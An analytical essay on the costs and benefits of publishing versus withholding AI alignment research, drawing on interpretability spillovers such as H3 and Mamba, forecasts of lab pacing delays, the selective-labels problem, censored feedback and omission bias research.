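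The argument that accelerations add up is correct but weaker than it seems, because safety benefits add up too. If a hundred people each brought powerful AI forward by three days, and their contributions didn't overlap, together they would bring it forward by most of a year. That would be a serious harm, and none of them would notice their own part in it. But if each of their projects is worth doing by itself, all hundred are worth doing together.

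### Hungry Hungry Hippos

The best-known spillover from interpretability is Hungry Hungry Hippos (H3), a 2022 design for language models. Most language models use attention, which compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text takes about four times as much computation. H3 replaces most of the attention with a state space model, which keeps a running summary of the text, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the computation.

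State space models were bad at looking things up. Given a list of names and phone numbers followed by one of the names, they often failed to produce the right number. Anthropic's interpretability researchers had already found that attention does this with induction heads, parts of a model that search for an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. H3's designers drew on that work to sketch how a small attention model solves a lookup task, then built H3 as a state space layer that could do the same.

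*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* treats H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. Its author expected that H3 and a successor, Hyena, would not shorten timelines much, and that designs of this type were unlikely to become the state of the art. But H3 showed that understanding models can help people improve them, which the author considered a strong argument against publishing most good interpretability research. The author remained unsure whether to publish, because alignment probably depends on interpretability and keeping that research private would have serious downsides.

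Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* partly because of the concern over H3, replied that the case should hardly change anyone's mind. Earlier capabilities papers had also credited interpretability, and as far as he knew, none of the resulting gains had lasted as models grew. Because so few such gains last, we learn little from each new case. But a lasting gain could matter a great deal, so he didn't conclude that researchers should publish everything.

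A more pessimistic commenter said that interpretability had done just as little for alignment. The commenter thought many more papers used it to improve capabilities than alignment, because capabilities work is easier and more people do it. The commenter expected even a solution to superposition (the packing of many concepts into few neurons) to do more harm than good, and recommended studying models' values instead of their general workings. Chan thought it unfair to judge exploratory research by whether it had already solved a specific problem.

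H3 never displaced attention, but later models built on its design. In December 2023 Tri Dao, one of H3's designers, and Albert Gu released Mamba, a state space model that simplified H3's layer, and used an induction-heads task as one of their tests. AI21, Nvidia and other companies have since released language models that combine Mamba layers with attention. So the author was right that H3 would not take over, but the line of work lasted longer than Chan's reply suggested it would. It is hard to say how much of that is due to interpretability, because engineers already knew that their state space models were failing at recall and might have fixed the problem without a theory of induction heads.

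### Counting cases and measuring effects

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) lists several examples besides H3. In 2013, two researchers worked out which parts of a picture a neural network was responding to, and used what they learned to find a record-setting image classifier. More recently, researchers noticed that image models were using unimportant patches of a picture as scratch space, and got better results by giving the models spare slots for that purpose. Studies of how models represent the position of each word helped engineers build models that can read very long texts.

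Potts was answering people who dismiss interpretability as useless, so he had a reason to count generously. He includes informal analysis by engineers who wouldn't call themselves interpretability researchers, and he gives no figures for how much each model improved. Much of this work also had nothing to do with alignment. Withholding an alignment paper doesn't stop engineers from studying their own models to improve them, and that work shortens the time until someone rediscovers what was withheld. Potts also thinks interpretability has not yet come close to making AI safer. If he is right, even a small spillover could have exceeded the safety benefit so far.

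Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed replacing arguments about spillover with measurements. Researchers would test a model before and after applying a safety method, recording both a safety metric, such as how well the method detects trojans (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), and a measure of general capability, such as accuracy across many ordinary tasks. If a method raises trojan detection from 70% to 85% and leaves general accuracy at 60%, it has improved safety without a measurable spillover. Hendrycks thought several areas of safety research would pass this test. He complained that, without such measurements, researchers ask others to trust their intuitions.

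Such a test would catch a "safety" method that works mainly by making the model more capable. But it measures only the method's effect on one model, so it can miss spillovers that come through ideas or investment. The induction heads paper would have shown no spillover on this test, because the work explained models without changing them, though other people could still use its ideas. The test might also have missed much of RLHF's effect. Text-davinci-003 was only a little more accurate than its predecessor, and the acceleration that worried Habryka came from investment in a product people liked.

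Another approach is to estimate spillovers from what researchers are trying to do. A grant evaluator for the Long-Term Future Fund, which funds AI safety researchers, guessed in a discussion about the fund that research aimed at a goal advances it about ten times as effectively as research only incidentally related to it. On that guess, a hundred alignment researchers advance capabilities about as much as ten capabilities researchers do. The evaluator was unsure of the multiplier and offered no data for it. Christiano had guessed the same factor in the model that the newcomer borrowed, but their agreement on a round number is weak evidence.

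The evaluator also observed that most capability advances made in the name of AI safety came from people who were trying to improve capabilities. GPT-3, for example, was not a side effect of alignment research. The evaluator's one exception was applied work on RLHF. Christiano likewise thought the strongest argument that safety-minded people had done harm was about their part in training language models, not RLHF. Anyone who counts GPT-3 as a spillover will therefore greatly overestimate the harm of publishing an alignment paper.

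### One company's delay and a published insight

A deliberate delay gives some sense of how large a shift of a few days is. In November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the company loses much less than six weeks of progress.

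Christiano's guess about the effect of four years of his own work, a few days, is therefore about as large as this estimate for a six-week delay at a leading AI company. That is a large effect for one person. The comparison is loose, because he was guessing about his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and the forecasters were modelling a period in which AI does much of the research. But if one of the hundred most influential people in the field moved the date by days, the average interpretability paper probably moved it by much less.

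Small effects matter more when they recur. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Each wait is only a third as long as the pretraining delay, but the estimated effect is more than ten times as large because the wait applies to every new model.

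A published insight also reaches every company and applies to every new model. If an insight makes progress 1% faster everywhere, and others would have found it a year later, it brings advanced AI forward by almost four days (1% of 365). If only one company had the insight, the date would move by that much only if that company was going to build advanced AI first. Likewise, a delay at one company changes the date little if a rival is a few weeks behind and keeps going. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, counts on published safety methods spreading to other companies, and any capabilities gain in those methods will spread with them.

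An unpublished insight may still spread beyond the company that found it. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, warns that thieves could take a company's algorithmic innovations even if it never builds a dangerous model with them. If a result is likely to leak within a few months, withholding it can be expected to delay its spread by only those months, even if others would have taken much longer to rediscover it.

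### When AI does the research

Rediscovery times are probably getting shorter, because AI systems now do part of the work. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing about 15 of its employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when it includes models from other companies. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

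If rediscovery speeds up in proportion, a result that would have taken others 12 months would take 6 months at twice the pace, or between 8 and 9 months at 1.4 times. Proportional speedup is a big assumption, since scoring better on well-defined tasks is different from having a new idea. But AI systems have recently solved famous open problems in mathematics, so it would be rash to assume they can't produce new ideas.

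Shorter rediscovery times weaken the case for withholding unless alignment research speeds up as much. Suppose withholding a result used to gain a year for alignment research and now gains six months. Withholding is then worth less than before, unless alignment research has doubled its pace and gets as much done in six months as it used to in a year.

AI assistance could also make spillovers more common. Someone had to read the interpretability paper on induction heads, see its use for a different kind of model and then build H3. A company with thousands of AI agents can have them try every promising idea in every new paper. Many papers that engineers would once have overlooked may then have some effect on capabilities, although other agents would soon have come up with many of the same ideas anyway.

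Outsiders will struggle to find out which of these effects is larger. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep such information from its rivals, but the stated reason may also be true. Evidence about what speeds up AI research can itself speed it up, so the companies that could best measure spillovers have grounds for not publishing what they know.

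## Why forgone research leaves little evidence

In his 1850 pamphlet *What is Seen and What is Not Seen*, the French economist Frédéric Bastiat describes a boy who breaks a window. His father pays a glazier six francs to replace it, and the neighbours console him by saying that such accidents keep glaziers in business. Bastiat replies that the father would otherwise have spent the six francs on something else, such as new shoes. Everyone sees the glazier's gain, but nobody sees the loss to the shoemaker, who doesn't know that he has lost a customer.

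When a team withholds a useful result, the researchers who would have built on it lose out, like the shoemaker in Bastiat's parable of the broken window. Bastiat could put the shoemaker's loss at six francs, because the father spent that sum on replacing the window and could not spend it again on shoes. The researchers' loss is harder to estimate, because there is no comparable figure for what a withheld paper would have led to.

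Bastiat thought some hidden costs could be justified. He had no objection to paying for a hundred thousand soldiers if France needed them to be safe, but he rejected the argument that the army was worthwhile because it gave soldiers and their suppliers a living. Withholding research can also be justified, but people making that decision still have to count what would be lost.

### What withholding costs

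Alignment research does much of its good through people other than its authors, and withholding it can cost the field several things:

- Follow-up work. Other researchers start from a result and find something its authors would have missed. If they get it a year late, so does everyone who builds on them.
- Criticism. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, describe two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour in a model. A third study found that both were partly right but that differences in method made them impossible to compare directly. That is much harder to discover if one of the teams keeps its paper private.
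- Better tools. People who use a tool find its faults and add what it lacks.
- New recruits. In a 2023 online discussion about publishing interpretability research, an academic at the University of Melbourne pointed out that colleagues in machine learning will publish something in any case. Drawing them into alignment therefore also takes them away from capabilities research, though the academic expected them to prefer topics useful for both.
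- Adoption by the companies that build AI, which are also the ones best placed to turn a safety method into a capabilities gain.

People occasionally mention research they have dropped. In the discussion of *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, a 2022 proposal, one participant reported dropping "a few research avenues" because they touched on capabilities ideas that weren't well known. The participant didn't say which ones, so nobody else can judge what they were worth. Researchers have measured some losses from secrecy in biology and patenting, but there are no comparable figures for alignment research.

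### One insight or many users

How much secrecy harms research depends on how a field makes progress. In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (April 2023), Nate Soares of MIRI argued that interpretability researchers should work in private once they understand AI well enough to advance capabilities significantly. He guessed that the field was not yet close to that point and conceded that secrecy does real harm to research.

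A commenter called 1a3orn replied that people underestimate those costs because they think of interpretability as mostly theory. If one big insight would solve the problem, a small group could look for it in private without much harm. But interpretability also produces tools, and "technology becomes good because it is used". Cars improved through many small changes. So did PyTorch, a machine learning library, as thousands of people complained, corrected a line of documentation or rewrote part of the code.

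Suppose a tool for inspecting models has 500 faults, and each of 500 users would find and fix a different one. If the tool is shared only with a trusted group of 20 of those users, they fix 4% of the faults. Those fixes provide more than 4% of the benefit if they address the worst faults, but the other 480 faults remain. Private sharing would lose much less if the tool's whole value lay in one idea that any of the 20 could apply.

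1a3orn accepted that open tools would probably advance capabilities too, but would still prefer a world where, in five years, capabilities are six months further ahead and everyone can easily look inside their models. They added that they might have the wrong picture, and that real progress must mix insights with tools. Some of the feared spillovers come from insights. H3's designers, for example, used the idea of induction heads, which didn't require polished software. 1a3orn's argument therefore supports releasing tools more strongly than releasing theories.

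In the 2023 discussion, another participant quoted 1a3orn's comment to argue against James Payor, who thought researchers overestimate what they gain by publishing instead of sharing their work within a trusted local group. Payor admired Anthropic's work on how language models compute, but thought publishing it had probably been harmful. It attracted good alignment researchers but also inspired engineers to design architectures such as Hyena, the successor to H3. He thought workshops could recruit people with much less risk, because the organisers choose whom to invite.

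Someone then asked Payor how a cluster could extend beyond one organisation. He answered that he mostly meant a single research group, for lack of better ideas. The closed community that Soares favoured would span several organisations, and its members would commit not to use what they learned to advance capabilities.

*Private alignment research sharing and coordination* had already proposed a hub for this purpose. Anyone could submit work to it, but only approved people could read the sensitive parts. The author asked about a dozen people in the field and found "zero enthusiastic takers" for the job of coordinating it. They thought the hub might be useful if it took off, but it didn't solve a problem any of them had. The author also expected researchers at large organisations to submit only work they would publish openly. Private circulation may therefore keep most of the benefit when only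 a handful of colleagues need the work, but wider circulation requires someone to build and run it.

### The hot stove effect

Bastiat wrote that experience teaches us that fire burns "by burning ourselves". A team that publishes a harmful paper may learn this way, but a team that withholds a useful one never sees the good it would have done, so experience gives the team no reason to change its mind. This is called censored feedback. People learn only from the options they took, because the ones they rejected produce no observable result.

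Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that censored feedback can make people and organisations look afraid of risk even if they don't dislike it. They called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. People who overrate an option try it again and discover their mistake, but those who underrate it stop trying it, so their mistake lasts. The bias works particularly against risky and novel options, since these can easily look worse at first than they are.

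*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) proves that the bias remains when people cut back on an option without giving it up. In its main example, applied here to publishing, the value of publishing a certain type of paper averages zero, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 1. A team publishes two such papers. If they do well on average, it publishes ten more, and if they do badly, only one more. It then averages all the results. This final average is negative 58.7% of the time, and its expected value is −0.141, although the true value is 0.

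A bad start has a lasting effect on a team's average because few later results dilute it. If a team's first two papers average +1, their total of 2 is spread over twelve papers, so the expected final average is about +0.17. If the first two average −1, their total of −2 is spread over only three papers, so the expected final average is about −0.67.

Let k be the number of papers at the start, h the number that follow a good start, l the number that follow a bad one, and σ the standard deviation. The expected error is

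−σ√k(h − l) / (√(2π)(k + l)(k + h)).

If the team stops completely after a bad start, l is 0 and the error grows to −0.235. Publishing one more paper after a bad start removes 40% of this bias. The error also grows in proportion to σ, so it is largest for research whose effects vary most.

Careful reasoning helps only partly. Bayesian learners allow for how few results they have seen, and their estimates are right when averaged across all learners. But if the values and results are normally distributed, more than half of the learners still end up with an estimate below that average, because a minority with high estimates pulls it up.

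Refusals can also leave a decision-maker with out-of-date knowledge. *Learning and Self-Reinforcing Behavior* (Meyer and Zwiebel, 2007) models someone whose information gets more precise with each acceptance and falls back to a baseline after a rejection. In the model, past acceptances have two effects that may oppose each other, so a refusal need not make further refusals more likely. But someone who has just refused has less precise information for judging the next case, which seems realistic in a field that changes as fast as AI.

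The hot stove effect is probably a better explanation of why caution persists than of why it starts. Most researchers who withhold work have never published anything harmful. They worry because of arguments about AI risk and a few famous cases such as RLHF. But a newcomer who starts with too low an opinion of publishing will keep that opinion, because they never publish anything that could correct it.

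### A reviewer's record

Statisticians call this gap in the data the selective labels problem. A label is the outcome of a case, and the data include it only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which introduced the term, uses the example of bail. If the judge keeps a defendant in jail, the court never finds out whether they would have returned for trial.

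This gap in the evidence makes lenient rules harder to test than strict ones. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made very small loans and wanted to automate its decisions. He could easily test a rule stricter than the loan officers' own, because he had repayment records for the loans it would have refused. He couldn't test a more lenient rule that way, because nobody had made the extra loans it would have approved.

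Suppose a reviewer considers 100 alignment papers, publishes 80 and withholds 20. The reviewer then sees harmful spillovers from 2 of the published papers. The record would be the same whether none or all of the withheld papers would have been harmful, so the total number of harmful papers could be anywhere from 2 to 22.

To see how much this matters, suppose a harmless paper is worth 1 to the world and a harmful one costs it 10.

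| Harmful papers among the 20 withheld | Effect of withholding all 20 |
|---|---|
| 0 | Loses 20 |
| 1 | Loses 9 |
| 2 | Gains 2 |
| 5 | Gains 35 |
| 20 | Gains 200 |

The reviewer was too cautious only if fewer than two of the withheld papers were harmful. Few people would believe the number is at either end of the range, but even someone who has narrowed it down to one, two or three can't tell whether the reviewer was too cautious. If the number is zero, the reviewer has withheld 20 useful papers and will never learn of the error.

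The published papers are a poor guide to how many of the withheld ones would have done harm. Harm followed from 2.5% of the published papers, and at that rate we would expect 0.5 harmful papers among the 20 withheld. But the reviewer withheld those 20 because they looked dangerous, perhaps for reasons that nobody wrote down. According to *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026), the data give only a range of answers when the decision-maker knew things that weren't recorded. To get a single figure, we would have to assume that papers with the same recorded features are equally likely to do harm whether or not the reviewer published them, and that every type of paper had some chance of publication. Neither assumption is likely to hold if the reviewer has any skill and refuses some topics outright.

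As with the loan data, the reviewer can use the record to test only stricter rules. Suppose a stricter rule would have stopped both harmful papers and ten harmless ones. The reviewer can work out from the files that this rule would have gained 20 and lost 10. The files don't show what a more lenient rule would have gained, so the reviewer will find direct evidence in them for tightening the rule but none for loosening it.

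### Published work is also hard to judge

The example assumes that the reviewer counted the harmful spillovers correctly, but many are hard to trace. Suppose 8 of the 80 published papers were harmful and the reviewer noticed only 2. On the same values, publishing the 80 papers did a net harm of 8, but the reviewer would record a net gain of 58 and not find out that they had been reckless.

This also limits what we can conclude from the hot stove effect. People who overrate the value of publishing will correct themselves only if they notice the harm their publications do. If they don't notice, they stay too optimistic, just as people who withhold too much stay too pessimistic.

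People can disagree widely about the effects of even very well-known research. In the 2023 discussion, two commenters argued over whether Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, had helped engineers build better models. One thought his articles might well be among the ten things top engineers would recommend to someone who wanted to improve. The other put the odds at about four to one against. They discussed betting on a survey, which could have settled that question but would not have shown how much sooner any advance came because of his work.

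The safety benefits of published work are uncertain as well. In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) complain that developers routinely withhold the materials needed to check the safety claims they publish about their most capable models, so the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. Outsiders can't judge how much good it did to publish a safety method if they can't tell whether the method works.

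When a paper is published, investigators can start by asking the engineers who cite it how much it helped. They can't do this for a withheld paper, because the engineers who might have used it never saw it.

### Recovering the missing evidence

A dated register would at least show what researchers had withheld and when. In 2022 the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked, in *Is there a convenient way to make “sealed” predictions?*, for a way to register secret ideas now and get credit for them later. Galileo did this by announcing a discovery as an anagram. The modern method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse. The researcher adds a long random sequence to the text, so that others can't guess the contents, and publishes the hash of the two together. When the researcher later reveals both, anyone can check that they produce the same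 hash.

People can cheat a register of sealed predictions by sealing ten and revealing only the one that came true. A public count of each person's entries would help, and so would a promise to reveal all of them on a fixed date. But that promise could force a researcher to release something still dangerous, and someone could steal the stored text. Researchers who drop an idea after an afternoon's thought are also unlikely to register it, so the register would miss most forgone research.

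*Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* warns that if researchers leave hazardous topics out of an open register of ongoing work, the gaps could show a newcomer where to look. It also expresses doubt that enough researchers would take part, and suggests that writing up failed projects might not be worth the effort.

Organisations that keep secrets have reasons to avoid good records. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* requires access lists, which are a partial record, but it calls them a minor security hazard and tells staff to share secret information by word of mouth where possible.

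Scheduled review could stop a mistaken refusal from lasting forever. Conjecture reviews its policy every quarter and updates the lists of who knows what, but the review doesn't require anyone to reconsider whether each secret should stay secret. A reviewer could do that once a year, and check whether the result has since become common knowledge or applies only to models that nobody builds any more. But the same people would usually be reviewing the same file with the same beliefs. If they release five of the 20 papers and all prove harmless, they have learned something about the five that worried them least, but any or all of the other 15 could still be harmful.

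When another team publishes a result that someone else has withheld, the reviewer learns how long rediscovery took and can see what engineers and safety researchers do with the result. Steven Byrnes's plan to withhold certain ideas until others publish them would provide this evidence if he kept dated notes.

Timing how long others take to rediscover withheld results underestimates the delay, because the results they find soonest are those where withholding mattered least. Suppose a reviewer has withheld ten results for two years, and others have found four of them, after 3, 5, 8 and 12 months. Those four took 7 months on average, but the other six have gone undiscovered for at least 24 months, so the median for all ten is more than three times that average. Someone who knows the withheld results also has to follow the literature and decide whether a similar paper contains the same idea.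 If the paper drew on a leak, it is not an independent discovery.

Releasing a random share of borderline papers would address the problem most directly. Where benefit and harm look about equal, choosing at random should lose little on average, and it removes the reviewer's choice of which papers to release. But it would take many papers. On the values in the table, publishing is better than withholding if fewer than one paper in 11 is harmful. To be 95% confident of that, the reviewer would need to release 32 borderline papers in a row without seeing any harm. At five a year this takes more than six years, and the reviewer has to recognise harm when it occurs. A run of 32 harmless papers would also be little evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. Denrell and March found a similar drawback in the setting they studied, where the protections against rejecting good options too early also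 make people persist longer with bad ones.

Reviewers who disagree can provide some of the same evidence without a coin toss. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City, where chance largely decides which judge hears a bail case. Lenient judges release some of the people whom strict judges would have jailed, so their cases help fill in the missing outcomes. Strict judges jailed some lower-risk defendants while releasing riskier ones. One group of stricter judges could have made all its extra detentions from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third of those detentions came from that 12%. Reviewers of alignment research might likewise be withholding the wrong papers, as well as too many or too few.

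An organisation could copy this by assigning papers at random to reviewers with different thresholds. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the same idea, that one decision-maker may accept a case another would have refused. The method can't work where publication needs unanimous consent, as it does at Conjecture. There are also far fewer alignment papers than New York bail cases. Where all the reviewers would refuse a paper, any estimate for it has to be extrapolated from papers that somebody accepted, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such extrapolation may be wrong.

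## Omission bias and its limits

Censored feedback can stop over-cautious researchers from discovering their mistake, but it doesn't explain why they were over-cautious to begin with. An obvious candidate is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by not acting. A researcher with this bias would feel worse about publishing a paper that sped up AI than about withholding one that would have given auditors a tool, even if both choices did the same damage.

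### Vaccines and cayenne pepper

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Participants gave the highest death rate from the vaccine at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who only wanted the child to survive should accept anything up to 9 deaths per 10,000. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that most answers were well below that. The reluctant participants accepted about 5 on average, and some would accept no risk.

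In the decision rule's notation, the benefit is 10 and the largest acceptable harm is 5, so a typical reluctant parent had a caution weight of 2. The weight was infinite for parents who accepted no risk.

People became more reluctant to vaccinate when they were missing information, even if the overall risk was the same. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) describes a version with a "risk group" of children whom the vaccine might kill, where nobody could test who belonged to the group. Researchers deciding whether to publish are often missing information too. Someone who knew more about the companies' plans might be able to tell whether the paper was dangerous.

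In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) looked for the same bias in moral judgements. In their first experiment, 57 students read about John, a club tennis player who is about to face the champion Ivan Lendl and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In some endings, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Lendl orders the dressing himself and John keeps quiet. About 65% of the students rated John's silence as less immoral than his recommendation, and only one rated an omission as worse. A second story, about a witness who either lies to the police or says nothing, produced almost the same result (68%).

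People might condemn the recommendation because it suggests a stronger wish to do harm than silence does. A second experiment controlled for this by having John stay silent only because Lendl ordered the dressing just as John was about to recommend it. Of the 36 participants, 33 agreed that John's intention was the same in both endings. Only a minority of those 33 still showed the bias. Ten thought the recommendation was worse, and none thought the silence was.

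In the fourth experiment, participants had to choose for themselves, which makes it more like a decision about publishing. An infection has a 20% chance of causing brain damage. A treatment removes that risk but has a 15% chance of causing brain damage itself. The 48 participants rated treating and doing nothing from −100 to 100, then did the same with the two percentages swapped. Overall they rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, although each was the riskier option equally often.

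Those 16 points rarely changed which option participants preferred. They preferred to do nothing in 13% of comparisons where treatment was safer, and preferred treatment in 2% of those where doing nothing was safer. The ratio of benefit to harm for the safer treatment is 20/15, or about 1.33, so only that 13% of answers implied a caution weight above 1.33. Most people in the vaccine study seem to have had a higher weight. The size of the bias evidently depends greatly on the problem and on how the experimenter asks about it.

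### The size of the effect

Connolly and Reb, in *Omission bias in vaccination decisions* (2003), disputed that people have a general bias towards omission. They thought asking people whether they would vaccinate would be more accurate than making them balance small probabilities, and they found a preference for vaccinating. Critics also suspected that the bias appeared only because participants saw the act and the omission side by side.

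Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020) tested that suspicion in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* by repeating the first Spranca experiment with 313 American online workers, each of whom saw only one ending of each story. They preregistered the study, recording their predictions and methods before collecting data. Participants still judged the harmful acts more harshly than the omissions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story.

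*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (Yeung, Yay and Feldman, 2022) combined 49 effects from 21 samples and estimated an overall effect of g = 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Here g is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a slight correction for small samples. Suppose one person rates a harmful act and another rates an equally harmful omission. If ratings follow a bell curve, the first person would be harsher 62% of the time at g = 0.45, compared with 50% at g = 0. At the ends of the interval, the figures would be 54% and 71%.

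The effect was weaker for decisions than for judgements of morality and blame. Tests for publication bias (the tendency of journals to print positive findings) gave mixed results, but the effect remained after most corrections. The underlying studies also disagreed. *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, an earlier version of the analysis, attributed 94% of the variation between results to real differences between the studies. It put the overall effect at 0.80, so the estimate is not very stable.

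Experiments with real money also give mixed results. *Is there an omission effect in prosocial behavior?* reports a laboratory experiment that found no omission effect in people's own choices about being generous. In *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment, norms, and judged causality*, Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues (2021) had groups of five play a game in which some players could gain money at a victim's expense and others could pay to undo the loss. A substantial minority preferred punishing the players who took the money to punishing those who refused to help, though many punished both.

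Handfield and colleagues point out that omission bias may be an efficient habit, because usually only a few people cause a harm, while many could have prevented it. Fining one person for dropping litter is easier than fining everyone who walked past it. Similarly, if a paper speeds up AI, critics can name its authors, but if nobody builds a useful safety tool, everyone in the field has failed to build it.

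### From vaccines to papers

The participants in these experiments were mostly students and online workers. They did not include alignment researchers, and no one was asked about publishing research. We can still ask how closely the conditions that produced the bias match those of a decision to withhold research.

Omission bias favors withholding research only if publishing feels like the act, as it does when a researcher has an idea and must decide whether to write it up. But if a conference has accepted the paper and will release it on Friday, withholding it means emailing the organisers and upsetting co-authors, so letting it come out is the omission. The bias should therefore most discourage projects nobody has started, and may even make people less likely to stop a dangerous paper that is about to be released.

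The researcher must also feel responsible for the spillover. Spranca and colleagues found that most of the students who excused John's silence thought he had done less to cause the stomach ache, and some pointed out that it was up to Lendl to ask about the dressing. Researchers who publish an alignment paper have a similar excuse, because engineers at some company chose to build the stronger model. Publishing and withholding both cause harm through other people's choices, so the difference between them should feel smaller than the difference between giving a child a fatal vaccine and leaving the child to catch flu.

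Omission bias also depends on who is harmed. According to Baron and Ritov, reluctance to vaccinate fell sharply when participants learned that the vaccine would kill only children who would have died of the flu anyway. If uncontrolled AI threatens everyone, a spillover mostly endangers the same people the safety work would protect. Researchers who see this overlap should be less biased, though they may well think of the two harms separately.

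Finally, the 2022 meta-analysis found some indication that omission bias depends on the person's role, and the earlier version suggested that it is stronger when the person has no clear responsibility for the victim. John had little responsibility for Lendl, but a researcher paid to make AI safer may feel that withholding a useful tool is negligent.

Omission bias probably pushes some researchers towards withholding, but it is unlikely to block many good projects by itself if the researchers' estimates of benefit and harm are sound. A caution weight of 2 would not stop typical safety research if Paul Christiano's guesses are roughly right. The bias matters more when benefit and harm are closely balanced, as with a foundational finding about how networks compute.

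### Loss aversion, status quo bias and fear

In the experiments, participants knew the probabilities. Researchers have to estimate them, and a bias can distort the estimates as well as the weight.

In the comments on *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, its author attributed the field's caution partly to loss aversion, since people fear making AI risk worse more than they enjoy reducing it. The author also blamed what they called status quo bias, meaning that people who do something, especially something like capabilities research, seem to take on responsibility for the problem. A third factor was fear, because any one person's effect on AI risk is indirect and uncertain, and frightened people doubt the uncertain benefits while believing in the uncertain harms. For example, they find it plausible that publishing a capabilities paper makes AI riskier by speeding it up, but not that worried capabilities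 researchers make it safer by lending the problem credibility.

The "status quo bias" in this explanation is closer to omission bias, because it concerns responsibility for acting. Ritov and Baron separated the two in 1992 with scenarios in which people had to act to keep things as they were. Participants tended to let things change. Later experiments, including some of Baron and Ritov's own, also found a separate attachment to the status quo.

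Loss aversion and omission bias both raise the caution weight, w. Fear instead changes the estimated benefit, S, and harm, T. Suppose a project really has S = 10 and T = 5. A frightened researcher who halves the benefit and raises the harm by half gets 5 and 7.5, and turns the project down. They accept a project only if S/2 > 1.5T, or S > 3T, so they behave like someone with a caution weight of 3. But they would sincerely deny giving harm any extra weight, and telling them to weigh both sides equally would not help.

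The author based this on personal experience and gave no measurements. Steven Byrnes suggested another motive, a principle like medicine's "first, do no harm", without saying whether he agreed with it. Emotions other than fear also distort estimates. A researcher who has spent a year on an idea and badly wants it to matter will tend to believe in its uncertain benefits and doubt its uncertain harms.

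### When publishing is the default

The effect of loss aversion depends on what people take as their starting point. Suppose a team counts losses double and has a finding with S = 10 and T = 6. If the team starts from the finding being unpublished, releasing it brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 6, which the team counts as 12. The team therefore withholds the finding, and the world loses a net benefit of 4.

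Now suppose the same team already thinks of its finding as public, because everyone expects the paper next week. Withholding it would avoid a harm of 6 but lose a benefit of 10, which feels like 20, so the team publishes. It would also publish if the benefit S were 6 and the harm T were 10, because losing 6 feels like losing 12. Publishing would then leave the world 4 worse off. In effect, the team's caution weight is 2 when secrecy is the default and ½ when publication is.

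Regret also depends on which choice is the default. In the classic finding, people expect to feel worse about a bad result if they caused it by acting. *Omission and commission in judgment and decision making* (Feldman, Kutscher and Yay, 2020) describes how this effect can weaken or reverse when people expect action. Marcel Zeelenberg and colleagues showed this in 2002 with decisions that followed a loss. A football coach whose team has just lost is expected to change something, and if he changes nothing and loses again, people think he will regret it more than if he had made a change and lost.

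Goalkeepers seem to have the same problem. In 2007 Michael Bar-Eli and colleagues analysed 286 penalty kicks and found that goalkeepers stayed in the centre only 6% of the time. They stopped a third of the shots when they stayed and about 13% when they dived. The researchers suggested that a goalkeeper feels worse about letting in a goal after standing still than after diving, because everyone expects a dive. The one-third save rate comes from only 18 kicks, and players would presumably start aiming elsewhere if goalkeepers stayed more often.

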